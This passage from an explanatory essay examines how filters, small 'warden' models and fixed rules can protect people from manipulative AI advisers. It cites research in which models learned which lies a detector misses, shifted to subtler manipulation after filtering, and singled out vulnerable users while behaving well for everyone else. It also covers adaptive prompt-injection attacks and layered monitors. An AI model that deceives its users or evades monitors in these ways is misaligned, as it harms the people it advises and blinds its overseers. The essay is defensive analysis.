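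AI judges also tend to favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across the nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the effect was larger with small judges. A small warden from the chatbot's own family might therefore accept the chatbot's unintentional errors. This is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, and in the user study of wardens, a Gemini warden protected people from a Gemini adviser.

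A persuader can also influence a language model that reads its messages. Goel and colleagues cite earlier findings that AI judges favour wordy answers, and the critic in the mathematics experiment learned to win by writing more. A persuader could address the warden directly, for example by claiming that the nurse's union had already approved the offer. Persuasion doesn't affect a signature check, which only compares numbers.

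### Can a defender be safe because it has no goals?

A filter might also deserve trust because it isn't an agent, meaning it doesn't act to bring about outcomes it prefers. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that non-agentic systems can help protect people even against agents more powerful than the systems themselves.

He defines manipulation by its effects rather than its methods. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. The nurse's chatbot therefore manipulates her if it gets her to accept shifts that she would judge a mistake after seeing the normal rate and thinking it over, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

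The definition handles omissions well and relies on the person's own judgement about what is good for her. But it would count an honest colleague's mistaken advice as manipulation, and it would not count a coach shaming a client into exercise that the client would endorse on reflection.

Researchers could measure manipulation in this sense by comparing people's choices before talking to an AI, after talking to it, and after proper research and reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, which is unrealistic when companies keep producing customised versions. He therefore wants AI systems to do much of the checking and to add missing context to what other AI systems write.

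Tarsney thinks these defenders have an easier job than persuaders. A defender can lead the nurse towards the choice she would endorse on reflection by showing her the relevant facts and giving her time. A persuader has to hide some of those facts from her and, if it lies, keep its lies consistent. He points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Einstein couldn't persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons.

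This advantage shrinks when the persuader works by selecting true facts, because it has no lies to keep consistent and a weak defender may not know what is missing. Tarsney also based his argument on the limits of clever humans, more than two years before Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-argued champion debaters. But their result doesn't refute him, because they didn't measure whether the AI moved people away from what they would conclude on reflection.

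Tarsney concedes that a hostile AI might need only one or two successes. He would therefore give defenders full information about the system they monitor and give that system as little information as possible about the defenders. The nurse's filter lacks this advantage because her employer runs the chatbot. But Tarsney also proposes laws that would require AI-generated text to carry a record of the prompt that produced it. If the hospital had plainly instructed its chatbot to fill shifts, even a word search could then alert her.

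It is less clear whether a small language model has no goals. Tarsney thought that language models didn't seem particularly agentic, since developers trained them on simple one-off tasks such as predicting the next word. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) agree that a model trained only to predict text has no goals, but they write that the usual further training on instructions and human feedback typically gives it some. Commercial models used as wardens have normally had that training, and making them smaller doesn't undo it.

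By Bengio and colleagues' standard, an ordinary classifier has no goals, but one that artificially gives double weight to one kind of answer has a preference. That seems awkward for a protective filter, which should usually treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. A designer can solve the problem by keeping the preference outside the model. The classifier estimates the probability *p* that a message is manipulative, and a written rule sets the threshold for a warning. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should warn when *pk* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 9, it warns above 10%, and anyone can read that threshold and object to it.

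Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division on a much larger scale. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate probabilities, with no memory between questions. Used as a guardrail, it would consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action violates at least one. If the chance exceeded a set threshold, the system would block the action.

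Scientist AI is a research plan, and the case for it is still developing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, cautions that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests supplementing the predictor with partially independent controls, which seems wise because capable models often make the same mistakes.

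### Must a guardrail match the intelligence it guards?

Scientist AI removes a defender's goals but not its capability. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. But Tarsney thinks a less capable defender can still be useful.

Ball and colleagues object that this requirement leaves the guarded AI with little purpose. If people had a trustworthy AI that was just as intelligent and cost about as much to run, they could use it instead of the untrusted one. If the guardrail were weaker, their theorems about fast filters would be an obstacle to any guarantee.

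The objection assumes that whoever chooses the guardrail also chooses the AI it guards. It is serious for a company deciding which AI to deploy, but the nurse can't replace her employer's chatbot. A trusted AI could advise her about the shifts, but she would still have to get them through the hospital's system. Scientist AI is also meant only to estimate probabilities, so it couldn't do an agent's work unless somebody turned it into an agent, which Bengio and colleagues admit is possible.

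The objection doesn't apply to narrow checks. The pay-rate rule looks for one figure and doesn't judge whether the advice is good, so it doesn't need to be as intelligent as the chatbot. It also couldn't do the chatbot's job, so the chatbot is still needed. The same is true of a signature check, and Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover either check. But the nurse gets a much narrower guarantee, limited to a pay rate or a sender's identity.

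A small warden is more open to the objection because it tries to judge whether advice is harmful. The objection would apply in full if its makers promised that it would catch every attack by a much more capable persuader, but not if they claimed only that it catches many ordinary attacks.

### Who controls the filter

A filter's rules have no aims of their own, but they may serve the aims of whoever wrote them. For example, a filter might never flag its supplier's own offers even though every line of its code is fair. To catch this, an auditor would have to notice that a rule was missing.

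Tarsney discusses who should run defensive systems for the public. Regulators could maintain the systems, perhaps funding them with a tax on the companies whose AI the systems check. He would want this only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, for instance if the people who rated the system's answers during training were a random sample of the population. AI companies could also agree to use defensive systems from reputable organisations, or charities could offer them as browser plug-ins. He is more comfortable with notes on all AI-generated content than with a government or large company choosing which content gets a critical note.

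An audit also covers only one version of a program. If the union can replace the filter without a new audit, the nurse has to trust the unaudited version too. Her phone could block any version whose hash doesn't match the one the auditors published, but then urgent fixes would have to wait for another audit.

Some of a filter's behaviour depends on information outside its code. The pay-rate rule compares the chatbot's figures with a published pay scale, so whoever edits the pay scale changes what the rule accepts. A signature check depends on its issuers' decisions, which an audit of the program on the nurse's phone wouldn't cover. She would be safer if the union wrote the rule, an outside auditor had to approve each update to the code, and a separate body published the pay scale where every member could see any change.

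## How long does protection last once the persuader adapts?

An audited filter stays the same until somebody replaces it, but a persuader can try a new message every few seconds. A detection rate measured in January may therefore be a poor guide to the nurse's protection in June.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter misses 1% of manipulative messages. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n such messages gets through is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 39% for 50 messages and 95% for 300. A chatbot that sends the nurse ten such messages a day would reach 300 in a month.

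A message that gets past the filter still has to persuade the person the filter protects. If one in ten of those messages does, the persuader's chance of success over 300 attempts is 26% rather than 95%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, and the true chance could be lower or higher if they aren't. A filter that applies a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so resending a blocked message gains the persuader nothing. But a persuader that notices which messages get through can improve its chances by sending more like them.

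Limiting the number of attempts helps a lot. If the filter permanently blocks a sender after three flagged messages, the chance that anything gets through first is only about 3%. But the filter would also block some honest senders. With a false positive rate of 2%, about 8% of them would be blocked within 50 messages. A persuader that can open new accounts can also get around the block, and the nurse can't easily block the chatbot her employer uses to assign shifts.

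### Optimising against an imperfect score

AI developers meet a related problem when they train models. They often use a reward model, which scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a writer model is optimized too strongly for a high score. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then raised the scores that a smaller reward model gave the writer's answers, either by picking the highest-scoring of n drafts or by training the writer further.

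The small scorer's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For the best of n drafts, true quality followed a simple formula:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the writer's usual ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

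| Drafts to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With larger scorers, true quality peaked higher and after more optimisation. The writer's size mattered much less. A writer with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but true quality peaked at almost the same point for both. This is mildly encouraging for weak filters because it suggests a more capable writer doesn't automatically defeat a scorer sooner. However, neither writer was trying to find the scorer's weaknesses.

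Optimising for an imperfect score doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The damage depends on whether the scorer overrates the answers that optimisation favours. With a hostile persuader it will, because the persuader is looking for manipulative messages that the filter rates as harmless. There may also be no early stage in which true quality improves, since the persuader isn't trying to be harmless.

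More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, and recorded the highest true quality each scorer could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 drafts. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

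Both experiments concern the quality of ordinary answers, so their numbers don't apply to manipulation. But a union that tries to make a fixed filter last longer by collecting more examples should expect diminishing returns.

### Training against a detector

Training against a lie detector can also make a model more honest, if the detector is good enough. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a language model on preferences that took a lie detector's verdicts into account. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. The share of lies changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

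That threshold is surprisingly high. If the model couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch, a lie would earn 2(1 − q) − q points on average, where q is the detection rate. This beats the 1 point for honesty only when q is below one third. The model kept lying at detection rates twice that high, which suggests that it had learned which lies the detector misses.

These results come from a training method in which the model tries out its own answers. Models that learned from a fixed set of examples lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The detector could also inspect the model's internal workings, which the nurse's filter can't. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. An employer that trained its chatbot against one filter could do the same if it had a reason to check.

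Filtering may also lead a persuader to switch from one kind of manipulation to another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). One chatbot learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which would be harder for a filter to recognise as manipulation.

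In another of their settings, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. An auditor who tested such a chatbot on 100 random users would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

### Which checks wear out

Defences previously tested only against fixed attacks have done much worse against adaptive ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the highest attack success rate on one model, averaged across defences, from 21.7% to 41.8%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to a growing imbalance, as the attacker keeps learning about a defence that isn't updated in response.

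A persuader can learn to evade a content check because every verdict reveals a little about which messages the check passes and which it flags. The nurse's filter may keep its verdicts on her phone, but her replies can reveal them. If she asks about the normal rate after every offer, the chatbot can infer that something is prompting her.

A persuader can't learn to beat a signature check through trial and error, because even a million failed attempts to forge the union's signature bring it no closer to the secret key. It will probably look for another route. AegisAI, which sells email protection, reports in *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026) that 72.6% of successful AI-written attacks passed the checks on the sender because the attackers were using real accounts they had broken into. The signature check still stops forgery as well as before, but fewer of the remaining attacks depend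 on forgery.

The pay-rate rule falls between the two. A chatbot can learn the rule at once, but if the rule requires the correct figure in the first line, the chatbot can satisfy it only by telling the nurse the rate. Knowing about the overnight wait doesn't help the chatbot get round it either, unless the chatbot can persuade her to switch it off.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested both kinds of defence in one system, a language model that answered questions using documents and web pages that might contain hostile instructions. One defence was a content check, a set of prompts that stripped out such instructions and marked how far to trust each source. It raised the share of attacks the system resisted from 27% to 94%, but that fell to 87% when testers adapted their attacks. The other defence was a small fixed program that decided which actions the system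 could take, based only on the channel through which an instruction arrived and not on its wording. Shkolnikov had proved by checking every case that no untrusted document could authorise an action, and this guarantee held throughout. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the program or mislabelled a channel.

Makers can repair a content check after each attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows what this could achieve, using a defence that covers the first t attacks on a numbered list after round t. If the list is infinite, every version of the defence misses some attacks, but attack n stops working after round n. With a finite list, some version eventually covers every attack.

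The rounds of attack and repair could go on for a very long time. There are so many possible messages that the rounds will never end unless each repair covers an enormous number of messages at once. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the attack, and a nurse who took a badly paid shift because of what her chatbot left out may never report it.

### The record of spam and phishing filters

Email providers have been repairing filters like this for decades. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. An earlier ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, reported much the same rate, so by Google's own account protection hasn't declined.

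But Google changed its filter to achieve this. It credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before (*Email scams surge over the holiday*). Google also reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Researchers call such changes concept drift. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) studies how they degrade filters trained on older examples.

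Attackers vary the parts of an attack that are easiest to change. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), the security company Cofense found that 76% of the links that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once, but 94% of the links reused infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. A list of known bad links would therefore miss most of these attacks, while a check on the infrastructure behind them could recognise far more. The company also found that 18% of malicious emails were plain conversation, which leaves a program that scans links and attachments with nothing to check. These emails are the closest to what the nurse's chatbot writes.

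A filter with a very high overall block rate can also protect poorly against the most careful attacks. AegisAI claims that AI-written attacks reach the inbox more than half the time, which could be true even with Google's 99.9% block rate. If 100 in every 100,000 malicious emails are carefully written and half of those get through, they add only 50 misses, or 0.05% of the total. At Gmail's scale, a miss rate of 0.1% would still let through about 14 million emails a day.

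Annual losses from internet crime reported to the FBI have meanwhile grown from $1 billion in 2015 to $20 billion in 2025, and complaints from 288,000 to more than a million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other type, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI puts that year's losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier, at $3 billion. These totals are a poor measure of email filters, because they include crimes that never involved email, and people may report more than they used to. Losses might also have been far higher without the filters.

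Gmail handles attacks on a huge number of people, and its users report what it misses, so one person's report can protect the next. The nurse's filter lacks this advantage because the chatbot writes each message for her alone, and the filter may never encounter a similar one again. Her union could pool reports from its members, but they would have to share parts of private conversations.

### Do layers help?

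Suppose the nurse runs three content checks, each of which misses 20% of manipulative messages. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of manipulative messages get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But capable models often make the same mistakes. If all three checks have half of their misses in common, about 10% get past.

| When the nurse sees a warning | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if half of misses are shared | Harmless messages flagged, if errors are independent |
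|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags (no other checks) | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Any of three checks flags | 0.8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three flag | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.1% |

If 20 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, a single check gives 16 correct warnings and about 20 false ones. Three checks that tend to miss the same messages give 18 correct warnings and about 58 false ones, so the two extra checks catch two more manipulative messages but add about 38 false warnings. Requiring two checks to agree works much better here, giving about 17 correct warnings and one false one.

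The table describes messages that nobody has designed to defeat the checks. A persuader that adapts will look for messages that all three miss, and these will be harder to find if the checks work differently from one another. The two parts of Shkolnikov's content check failed on different attacks, and they did better together than either did alone.

Combining different kinds of checks gives more protection, because a clever argument has no effect on a signature check or a waiting period. If a scammer breaks into the real payroll account, his message passes the signature check, but a delay on payments to new recipients could still stop him. Each check has to address the threat in question, though. The nurse's chatbot passes an origin check every time, so that check adds no protection against its advice.

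### Strong advice and simple limits

Layers can also have different powers. A simple program could decide what is allowed, while a stronger and less trusted model could only add warnings. The nurse would keep her overnight wait and pay-rate rule in ordinary code. A strong model would read the chat and warn her if it detected, for example, that the chatbot never mentions her exhaustion. It couldn't shorten the wait, delete a message or accept a shift. If the model turned out to be hostile, both simple checks would still work.

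Shkolnikov's system separates advice from authority in a similar way. He allows that a supplier may have trained the language model to evade his content check. Such a model could distort the answers, but it couldn't authorise an action. The fixed program also gives anything drawn from several sources the trust level of the least trusted source, so a hostile web page doesn't gain authority when the model summarises it.

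If the strong model were also allowed to block things, it still couldn't permit anything that the simple checks forbid, but it could stop anything else, including a well-paid shift that starts tonight or a message from the union.

Even a model that can only warn can do harm. If the nurse is comparing offers from eight agencies and the model warns her about seven, it has more or less chosen for her. It could also raise so many false alarms that she stops reading warnings, and she might then ignore the pay-rate reminder too if it looks the same. And because the model writes its own notes, it can use them to persuade her.

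A simple program could limit some of this. It could allow only three warnings a day, cap their length, require each one to quote the sentence that triggered it, and show the pay-rate reminder in a different colour. Fixed wording would prevent the model from arguing with her, but the warden simulations suggest that it would also make the warnings much less effective. A persuader could also exploit the daily limit by provoking three warnings early in the day and saving its real attempt for the evening.

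False alarms leave evidence. The union could review a sample of warnings and notice that most of the baseless ones concerned a single rival agency. Missed warnings would be harder to notice, and the nurse might take the model's silence as reassurance. The union could test for them by adding manipulative messages to some chats, provided that the model can't tell the tests from real conversations.
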